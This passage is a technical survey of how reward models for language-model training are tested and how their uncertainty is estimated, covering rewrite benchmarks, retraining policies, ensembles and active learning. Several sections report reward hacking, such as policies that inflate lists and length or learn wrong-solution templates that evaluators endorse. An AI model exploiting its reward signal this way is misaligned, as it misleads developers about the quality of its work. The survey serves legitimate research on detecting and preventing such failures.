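A developer can also rewrite both responses in an existing pair in a way that should leave the better one better. If the reward model then reverses its ranking, it is wrong about at least one version of the pair. This test needs no new labels. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such rewrites to the pairs in RewardBench and tested ten of RewardBench's top reward models. Some rewrites are trivial, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate typing errors or paraphrase the text, and a few are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to each line of a correct program and "# good" to each line of a faulty one.

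Accuracy fell across models and rewrites, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. One rewrite exposed a flaw in the RewardBench benchmark, where every correct math solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score came from recognizing the format. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

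A drop is not always an error, because an automatic paraphrase can change a response's meaning, and typing errors can damage one response more than the other. But a formatting change that affects both responses equally gives no reason to reverse their ranking.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be more consistent. They paraphrased each training response y as ỹ and added a penalty to the loss,

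α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

which pushes the two scores together. On the harder chat pairs, rewriting cost an ordinary reward model 16.6 percentage points of accuracy and the consistent one only 8.7. The benefit extended to rewrites that were nothing like paraphrases. The price was lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. On safety pairs, which the training data didn't include, the consistent model was less accurate even after rewriting.

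A reward model can pass this test and still reward the wrong thing, because a model that overrates flattery will probably overrate a paraphrase of it too.

### Change the domain or the preference

To find out whether a reward model works on a new subject, a developer needs labeled examples from that subject. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides them for six areas: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. In most areas, the model must score the one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

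When a prompt has several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct color should score higher than every wrong answer. The gap between right and wrong scores should also be larger than the spread among the correct colors. Otherwise, optimization might push a policy toward "green" over "red" more strongly than it pushes it away from "brown".

The responses come from 20 language models because a benchmark with responses from only one would favor the reward models related to that model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text generated by their own base model or its relatives.

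Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average, 84.1%, among the reward models that Malik and colleagues list. In *Skill-RM*'s comparison, published in June 2026, it still led the existing reasoning and rubric-based systems, which scored between 67.3% and 82.3%. However, scores from different papers are not always comparable. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the benchmark into pairs, on which GPT-5 scored 93.4% and the reward model RRM-32B scored 88.5%. *Skill-RM* lists RRM-32B at 70.1%. The two RRM-32B scores are compatible, because a model that wins each of three independent comparisons 88.5% of the time wins all three only 69% of the time.

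Scores also differ widely between areas. The 84.1% average includes 96.7% for safety and 66.3% for precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) presents a system that grades responses against written criteria. The system scored 81.9% on precise instructions, where a Skywork model got 64.1%, but only 72.4% on safety, where the Skywork model got 96.7% after training on a dedicated safety dataset. A developer should therefore look at the scores in the areas closest to the planned use. A good score is evidence only about that area, and only for the kinds of mistakes the benchmark contains.

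*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model's scores follow the request when users want different things within one subject. Language models wrote four responses to the same question that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that made it the best of the four. In an example about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition, and another requests an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether the ranking stays the same when the wording changes. The benchmark contains 1,097 such sets of four responses.

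The best of 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B, picked the right response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It is a large language model that the researchers prompted to rank all four responses at once. The much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B came within about 0.1 percentage points of it and was far more stable, giving the same ranking across the three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

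The Skywork model was right on 70% of single pairs. If its errors were independent, it would pick the best of four only 34% of the time, so its mistakes must be concentrated on certain prompts. The benchmark also supports the previous section's finding about rewording, since a reward head reached 63% on pairs while an implicit reward model with the same base model reached only 55%.

A failure on *RMGAP* suggests that a reward model scores some general notion of quality regardless of what the user requested. That matters for a general assistant but hardly at all for a policy that always writes in one style. The labels are also less certain than those for math or code. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people inspected only a 20% sample.

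### Separate features that went together

A more targeted test separates features that coincided in the training comparisons. Suppose that in the training clips, a robot arm that reaches its target also tends to move slowly. The developer can then make clips of a slow reach, a fast reach, a slow miss and a fast miss. If the model has learned to reward reaching, both reaches will score higher than both misses. If the slow miss scores higher than the fast reach, the model has learned to reward slowness at least in part.

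Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated control tasks with a known true reward. Their reward models had very low error on held-out comparisons, but policies trained on them did badly. Optimization drove the policies to states unlike those in the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Irrelevant features that correlated with the preferences made the problem worse, as did noisy preferences and states the model could only partly observe.

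Clymer and colleagues' instruction-following tests, described in the previous section, apply the same idea to language models. The method can only test features that someone has thought of, so a reward model that passes a test for speed may still depend on the color of the target.

Some newer reward models write an explanation before choosing a response, and these explanations can also be checked for misleading cues. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation and a reward model that must choose between a consoling response and a clinical one. The model correctly picks the consoling response, but its explanation gives the bulleted list as the reason. The researchers call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct choices whose explanation misses the reason in a reference explanation.

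They compared RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B, a general language model they used as a reward model. The two were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, with differences of at most 0.6 points, but their explanations differed:

| Benchmark | RRM-32B: correct choice, wrong reason | Qwen3-14B: correct choice, wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 36.7% | 20.1% |
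| PPE-Preference | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the other explanations matched them. It also had by far the lowest rates of spurious correctness, between 1.6% and 5.6%, so the measure may partly reflect similarity to Gemini. A written explanation also may not describe what actually determined the choice. The measure can't be used on reward models that output only a number, because they give no explanation to check.

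### Train a new policy on the frozen reward

The most direct test is to freeze the reward model, train a new policy on it, and judge the policy's behavior by some other means. The reward model's own scores can't serve as the test because training the policy raises them.

A reward model can fail this test even if an earlier policy learned well from it. When the two train together, the reward model only has to guide the policy onward from its current behavior. Suppose early comparisons teach a simulated robot to stand up and later ones teach it to walk. By the end, the reward model may no longer distinguish standing from lying down, because the recent comparisons show only walking. This doesn't affect the original policy, which already stands, but a new policy that starts on the floor gets no extra reward for getting up.

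McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) called such cases relearning failures in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They found these failures in small tabular tasks and in continuous control tasks. Their severity depended on the reward model's design and the trajectories in the dataset. The paper recommended that researchers more often evaluate learned rewards by retraining policies on them, since most earlier work had judged only the policy trained alongside the reward.

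A run may fail because the optimizer got stuck rather than because the learned reward is wrong. In a simulator with a known reward, a developer can check this by training another policy on the true reward with the same settings. A successful run is good evidence that the learned reward works with that starting policy, optimizer and amount of training, but another combination may lead to behavior that the run never reached.

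The test also takes a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues ran their benchmark on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model in about 8 minutes, but training one policy took them two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours.

### Whether the cheaper tests predict the trained policy

Because of this difference in cost, developers would like to choose a reward model by its benchmark score. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

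Malik and colleagues tested their new benchmark in two ways. First, they used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on questions about math, code, facts and instructions. The benchmark score predicted the results well, with a linear correlation of 0.87. Then they trained policies on 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on demonstrations, which averaged 54.1 on the final tasks.

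| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the policy, good scores (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Related to the policy, poor scores (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Related to the policy, trained on other prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

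The benchmark identified the very poor reward models but did not help in choosing among the good ones. In the first row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points and the trained policies by only 1.2, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored just 55.6. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, also gave the best result in best-of-16 sampling, but with PPO it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Four other measures, from three earlier benchmarks, showed the same pattern.

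One possible explanation is how far each method moves the policy. Best-of-16 sampling chooses among responses the policy already gives and moves it only 1.8 nats, while PPO can make rare responses common. Malik and colleagues instead stress the match between reward model and policy. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts. The evidence for this is limited because all three mismatched reward models came from the same Llama model, but the performance losses are large.

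Lai and colleagues' work on explanations offers a more specific predictor, the reward model's rate of spurious correctness. They trained two copies of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, one with RRM-32B as the reward model and the other with Qwen3-14B. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on a mix of general, science, code and instruction-following tasks. The reward models' rates of spurious correctness predicted this difference, while their benchmark accuracy, which was similar, did not.

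Qwen3-14B is from the same family as the policy, so this match may have contributed to the result. Another experiment avoids this problem by starting both reward models from the same Qwen3 base. Training one of them to match the reference explanations as well as the labels cut spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 46.9% to 29.2%, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. Policies trained on reward models that had also learned to match the explanations were consistently better.

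Shang, Strauss and colleagues explain in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) why counting errors is a poor way to judge a reward model. Accuracy treats every misordered pair as equally bad, but different errors affect training differently. Misordering two terrible responses usually does no harm, because a response that scores below the policy's current average generally loses probability anyway.

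Some reward model errors help training. In the simplest version of their analysis, the training pressure toward a response equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy gives a worthless response (reward 0) 90% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 9.9% of the time and an excellent one (1) 0.1% of the time. The average reward is about 0.05, so the pressure toward the mediocre response is 0.099 × 0.45, about 47 times the pressure toward the excellent one. Training can stall at the mediocre response for a long time. A less accurate reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response 0 prevents this stall.

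Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have little effect on training. This is compatible with the result of Fluri and colleagues that one overrated response in a billion can ruin a policy, because that result concerns the policy that fully maximizes the penalized reward. The guarantee from Shang and colleagues covers a limited training time and weakens quickly as training continues. With feature vectors of length 1 and a scoring error of 2, the overrated responses must have a total probability below about one in 2 million to keep the policy within 1% of the correct one for one unit of time. For two units, the limit is about one in 49 billion.

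The analysis assumes a simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. The researchers also tested it on real language models, using versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm. Across the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, these versions usually predicted the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak. Because the harm from an error depends on which responses the policy is likely to give, no fixed benchmark score can be right for every policy.

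The evidence for the other tests is thinner. In best-of-64 sampling, responses chosen by Wu and colleagues' paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen by an ordinary one, as judged by the language model that had written the paraphrases. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Zhou and Li did not test whether *RMGAP* scores predict anything about policies, and Christian and colleagues leave open how the token rankings affect a trained policy.

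| Test | Failure it can reveal | Evidence that it predicts policy quality |
|---|---|---|
| Score every one-token response | Extreme scores for particular words; disagreement between reward models | None so far |
| Rewrite both responses | Dependence on format, spelling or phrasing | Some, for best-of-64 |
| Change the domain | Poor judgment in a particular subject | Strong for best-of-16; for PPO, only identifies very poor models |
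| Change the requested style | Scores that don't follow the request | Not tested for *RMGAP* |
| Separate correlated features | Reward for a cue instead of the goal | Failures in control tasks; for written explanations, a few language model runs |
| Train a new policy | High scores for bad behavior that optimization finds; missing guidance early in training | Direct, for the setup tested |

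## Estimate the reward model's uncertainty

The previous section's tests reveal only failures that someone thought to look for. A developer would also like an error estimate for every score, including scores for behavior that nobody has tested. In the flattery example, the comparisons determine the effect of correctness but not the effect of flattery, so the estimated error should be small for correctness and large for flattery.

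### Missing data and divided raters

A standard reward model already gives a probability for each pair, but a value near 50% can mean either that the model has too little data to predict which response raters prefer or that raters are evenly split, as they might be between two good poems. More comparisons could remove the first kind of uncertainty, which is called epistemic. They would only confirm an even split, because that uncertainty comes from noise in raters' judgments and is called aleatoric.

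Telling them apart takes several reward models that all fit the data. Let p be the probability that one of these models gives for preferring y to y′. The variance of a rater's choice, counted as 1 for y and 0 for y′, then splits into two parts:

total variance = (variance of p across the models) + (average of p(1 − p)).

The variance of p across models is the epistemic part, and the average of p(1 − p) is the noise. If every model gives 50%, the two parts are 0 and 0.25. If half the models give 10% and half give 90%, they are 0.16 and 0.09. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but only the second has a disagreement between models that new labels could resolve.

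The Bradley–Terry model attributes all noise to the rater's choice and gives each behavior one fixed reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, therefore treats all uncertainty about the reward itself as epistemic.

### A Bayesian linear head

The easiest method to follow by hand keeps the language model frozen and puts a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward head. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision. The comparisons then narrow this distribution. The Laplace approximation treats the result as another normal distribution, centered on the best-fitting weights, with covariance H⁻¹, where

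H = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) · z zᵀ + λI.

As before, z is the pair's feature difference, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about the reward gap of a new pair is

u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p) because it changes whenever the weights do, so including it would mean recomputing the whole sum each time.

In the original flattery example, fifty pairs differ by (1, 0, 0) and fifty by (1, 1, 0). With λ = 1 and no factor p(1 − p), the rows of H are (101, 50, 0), (50, 51, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which leads to these uncertainties:

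| New pair differs in | Difference z | Uncertainty u(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | (1, 0, 0) | 0.14 |
| Length | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 |
| Flattery | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Correctness, with flattery on the other side | (1, 0, −1) | 1.01 |

The uncertainty for flattery, 1/√λ, comes entirely from the prior. With λ = 0.01 it would be 10, while the uncertainties for correctness and length would hardly change. One comparison that differs only in flattery would lower it from 1.00 to 0.71, and 24 such comparisons would lower it to 0.20. Apart from the prior, u(z) is Zhu and colleagues' coverage measure divided by the square root of the number of comparisons.

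Leaving out p(1 − p) makes the uncertainty estimates too small, because a nearly certain choice gives little information about the exact size of the gap. With the factor included, at gaps of 2 and 3, the uncertainty is 0.38 for correctness and 0.61 for length. The simplified figures are therefore better used for ranking pairs than as literal error bars.

The distribution over weights also gives the probability that the model has a pair in the wrong order. This probability is Φ(−|gap| / u), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this kind of calculation for a response's advantage over the average. Suppose the fitted flattery weight is 0, so the correct plain answer leads the wrong flattering one by 2 points. The probability of a wrong order is then about 2% with λ = 1 and 42% with λ = 0.01. The comparisons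 don't favor either figure, so the prior has to be chosen on other grounds.

Developers can add this estimate to a finished reward model without changing how they train it, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does. But the method uses the language model's features as they are. If the language model represents flattery and politeness almost identically, comparisons about politeness will lower the estimated uncertainty about flattery, even if raters judge the two differently.

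### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble consists of K reward models that a developer trains on the same preferences. Their average is the score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty:

r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ rₖ(x, y)

u(x, y) = √(Σ (rₖ(x, y) − r(x, y))² / (K − 1)).

The flattery example shows why disagreement can reveal missing data. Gradient descent never changes the flattery weight, so each member keeps its own random starting value. The members therefore agree about correctness but not flattery, and the spread of their starting values acts as the prior. Ordinary regularization would pull all the flattery weights to 0 and remove the disagreement without any new evidence. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* can instead use a penalty that pulls each member toward its own starting weights.

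Ensemble members can share more or less of the network. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied a pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new random output layer and trained all the weights. They also trained each copy on a different random half of the comparisons. Training a separate adapter (a small set of additional weights inside a shared language model) for each member takes less compute. Training only separate heads on frozen features takes the least.

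Dropout produces an ensemble from one network. It switches off a random selection of units in the last hidden layer, computes the reward, and repeats this with K different selections. *RewardUQ* applies dropout to an implicit reward model, whose score comes from the policy's probabilities.

### Why ensemble scores must be centered

Two ensemble members can agree completely about a pair and still give very different scores. Suppose one member scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them −5 and −7. Both score the first response 2 points higher, so they predict the same choices, yet the standard deviation of the scores is 5.7 for each response.

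The cause is the arbitrary constant in the Bradley–Terry model, which can differ for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that it also makes the median or minimum of an ensemble meaningless. In the example, the minimum always comes from the second member. They add a small penalty to the training loss,

η · (r(x, y) + r(x, y′))²,

which pulls the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of 0. Both members then give about 1 and −1, and the false disagreement disappears.

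Another solution is to measure disagreement about the gap between two responses' scores, where the constant cancels. Gleave and Irving's ensemble does this by taking the variance of the predicted preference probabilities. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a model that reads both responses together and outputs only the gap. They argue that uncertainty about a single score isn't well defined because of the constant.

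### Heads that predict a variance

Some reward models have a second output for the spread s of a response's reward. They treat the reward as a random draw with mean r and standard deviation s, so that

P(y preferred to y′) = Φ((r(y) − r(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)).

The spread describes how much raters differ about a response, so it estimates noise rather than missing data. For an unfamiliar response, the predicted spread is itself an extrapolation. A small value may only mean that raters agreed about responses with similar features.

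Preferences don't determine the size of the spread either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every mean r and every spread s by the same positive number leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. For example, if two responses have means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, raters prefer the first 76% of the time, and the same is true if the means are 10 and 0 and the spreads are 10. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by fixing the amount of noise, which sets the scale of the rewards.

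Fang and colleagues solve it with two labels for individual responses, which record whether the response is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of passing each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and r = τ₁ + s · Φ⁻¹(q₁).

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 93% of raters place a response above the low threshold and 31% above the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is 1. Most preference datasets lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues derived them from the scores of another reward model or a language model judge. Their method did better than the alternatives on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. But any mistakes in the model's or judge's scores carry over into both r and s.

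### How the methods compare

Most studies adopt one uncertainty method without comparing it to others. *RewardUQ* tests four of them under the same conditions:

| Method | What varies | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on frozen features | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 adapters, each with its own head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random selections of units in an implicit reward model | 4 billion |
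| Bayesian linear head | The weights of one head on frozen features | 32 billion |

The researchers trained on three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000), and tested on RewardBench. They started from either general Qwen 3 language models or Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models further trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

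Each method gives an interval around a response's score. In the study, a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. This rule can be too cautious, because uncertainty that the two scores share widens both intervals but cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the flattery example, if a correct and a wrong answer are equally flattering, each score has an uncertainty of about 1, but the difference between them has an uncertainty of only 0.14.

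To rank the methods, the researchers reward confidence in correct predictions and penalize confidence in wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Suppose a model orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If it is confident about 70 of the correct predictions and 8 of the wrong ones, it scores 0.61. If it is confident about all 100 predictions, it scores 0.40.

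The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. The two methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general Qwen 3 model. With the Qwen model, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can adjust the features. This fits the earlier finding that a head on frozen features extrapolates according to what the language model represents as similar. Part of the difference also comes from data, since the Skywork models had already learned from hundreds of times as many preferences. Most earlier studies started from general models, and the researchers think those studies could have got better results by starting from reward models.

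The study also measures calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For the two Qwen 3 models it examines in detail, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average mismatch was below 0.1. The bound error, which is how much the upper and lower bounds on the probabilities were too tight, was below 0.01 on average for these models. Across all settings, it was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble on the largest general model. A low bound error does not make the bounds useful, because an interval from 0% to 100% has a bound error of 0.

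*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to avoid mixing the quality of the uncertainty estimates with the quirks of reinforcement learning. Its results therefore can't show whether the estimated uncertainty rises on the unusual responses that an optimizer finds.

### When all members are wrong together

A reward model's uncertainty can be well calibrated on average and still be low where the model is wrong. Gleave and Irving showed this in 2022 with the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs, with labels drawn from those probabilities. This let them separate the ensemble's error from the noise in the labels.

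On the human labels, the predicted probabilities were well calibrated. But the rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was only 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving calculated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label also worked no better than choosing at random. They tested only one task, and suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

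Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation by pretraining five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

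All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged on the responses that best-of-N sampling selected. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the one making the selection scored its choices higher than the others did, and this gap persisted in larger models. Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds therefore share many errors.

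More varied ensembles also gave better results. In best-of-N sampling on the summarization task, with a larger reward model as judge, the selected summaries beat those of the starting policy at these rates:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

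But even different pretraining seeds did not prevent shared errors. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses did. Policies trained on three of the five members alone reached about the same level. In the summarization task, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and the amount of text it copied from the post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and dropped specific numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be uncertain about close calls and too confident far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

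A similar failure occurs when language models are the evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgments of several evaluators and tested it on grade-school math problems. Accuracy improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators endorsed.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose member j's error on a response is c + eⱼ, where all members share c and the eⱼ are independent. For J members, with disagreement measured as the average squared distance from the ensemble's mean,

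variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(e) / J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(e).

The shared error appears only in the first formula. Suppose an ensemble of five has Var(c) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.25. Its error variance is 1.05, and its disagreement is 0.2. A second ensemble of five has no shared error and Var(e) = 1.25, so each member is as inaccurate as each member of the first. Its error variance is only 0.25, but its disagreement is 1. The second ensemble therefore looks five times as uncertain even though it is more accurate. Adding members to the first ensemble barely helps, because its error variance can't fall below 1.

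Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a corresponding result for policies. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from the same training process and let r̄ be the average over infinitely many draws. As n grows, the policy that maximizes the average reward of n models, with a KL penalty, approaches the true reward of the policy that maximizes r̄ with the same penalty. The gap shrinks like 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, a large ensemble solves the problem. If every training run tends to overrate lists, r̄ does too, and the policy writes too many lists even when the ensemble is large.

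The constant in front of the 1/√n rate can also be very large. In the worst case, it grows like e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest reward in absolute value and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, that expression is almost 5 billion.

No analysis of the ensemble members' scores alone can find an error that all the members share. If every member scores lists 2 points higher, the scores are the same whether or not lists deserve those points. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding a shared error requires either outside information about quality or further assumptions.

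### Measure distance from the data

Disagreement can be low far from the comparisons, so some methods measure the distance itself. Xu and colleagues use a method called SNGP, which resembles the Bayesian linear head but first passes the features through random cosine functions. This changes what happens far from the data. In the linear example, a pair that differs ten times as much in correctness has ten times the gap and ten times the uncertainty, so the model is as sure of the order as before. With enough cosine features, the uncertainty instead approaches the level of the prior as a pair moves away from the training pairs in any direction. The model then divides the predicted gap by

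u = √(1 + k · φᵀ S φ),

where φ contains the cosine features of the pair, S is their posterior covariance (the counterpart of H⁻¹) and k is a scaling factor. As u grows, the predicted preference moves toward 50%.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses and use its squared error on a new response as the uncertainty estimate. When they subtracted this estimate from the reward in best-of-512 sampling on math problems, accuracy rose from 71% to as much as 81%. Predicting the features of a random network instead raised accuracy to at most 75%, so the choice of features matters. Larger prediction networks predicted the features more accurately but detected unusual responses less well, because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar text.

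Their training responses come from the policy, not from the comparisons. If the policy often flatters users, flattery will look familiar even though no comparison determines its reward. The method is useful against rare exploits because it detects responses that are unusual for the policy, but it does not measure how well the raters' judgments support a score.

### Check the estimate outside the data

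A developer can first compute the reward model's uncertainty on behavior known to lie outside the comparisons, such as pairs that differ in flattery, requests in a new language, or the output of an already optimized policy. If the uncertainty is no higher there than on held-out comparisons, the developer can't use it to detect extrapolation. Next, the developer can label a sample of the outside behavior and check whether the model makes more mistakes where its uncertainty is higher.

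Xu and colleagues' model passes both checks. They trained it on a HelpSteer2 preference dataset and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates content from style. Uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on the training and validation data, and within each benchmark, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs.

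It is important to check whether uncertainty correlates with error among the unfamiliar pairs alone. If a developer mixes familiar and unfamiliar pairs, the two can correlate just because the unfamiliar pairs are harder and have higher uncertainty as a group. The estimate might still be useless for telling which unfamiliar scores are wrong.

Distance and disagreement can also conflict as measures of uncertainty. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies trained with a larger DPO penalty β produced responses closer to the reward model's training data, yet the ensemble's uncertainty about them was higher. The paper suggests that the low diversity of these responses played a part. Its distance measure is also crude, since it compares each response with the average of the training data. A response can be near that average and still differ from the data in a feature that no rater judged.

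Labels are most valuable for responses with a high score and low uncertainty, because errors shared by all ensemble members are hidden there. An automatic judge can supply these labels, but its mistakes distort the result. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the judge is indistinguishable from an error that all ensemble members share. They correct for this with two judges whose mistakes are independent, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate language model. The developer measures the ensemble's error against each judge and takes the covariance of the two results, which cancels the judges' noise. Two language models with similar training would not work as well, because both may score unnecessary lists too highly.

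## Choose which comparisons to collect

An uncertainty estimate also shows where new labels would help. In the flattery example, raters have made a hundred comparisons about correctness and length and none about flattery. Another comparison about correctness would barely improve the reward model, but one about flattery would start to fill its largest gap. Choosing comparisons this way is called active learning, and the rule that scores candidate comparisons by how useful their labels would be is called an acquisition function.

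### The loop

The developer proposes candidate comparisons, scores them, asks raters about the highest-scoring ones and refits the reward model before the next round. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) run this loop on a language model with 9 billion parameters. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. A hundred small networks on shared features predict the rater's choice for every pair, and the rater compares the pair for which those predictions vary most. The researchers then use the 64 answers to update both the reward model and the policy.

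Methods differ in which prompts they use, where the responses come from, and which pairs they compare. Asghari and colleagues use every prompt and select only the pair. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also selects prompts, favoring those on which the policy's responses are least predictable. The responses can come from the current policy or from other sources. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects one response per prompt from each of 30 open language models, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt.

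The developer must also decide how often to refit the reward model. Human labeling is easier to organize in large batches, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) studies the case where the developer picks every pair before any rater has answered. But a large batch can waste labels, because the highest-scoring pairs may all concern the same feature.

### Six rules and their typical mistakes

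Let p be the probability, under one plausible reward model, that y is preferred to y′, and let p̄ be the average of p over all plausible models.

**Ensemble disagreement** selects the pair with the largest variance of p across the ensemble. Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017 and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random. The rule misses errors that all the members share. It also doesn't account for how noisy the rater's answer will be, so a close call ranks as high as an easy choice with the same variance.

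**Volume removal** selects the pair with the largest value of

min(p̄, 1 − p̄).

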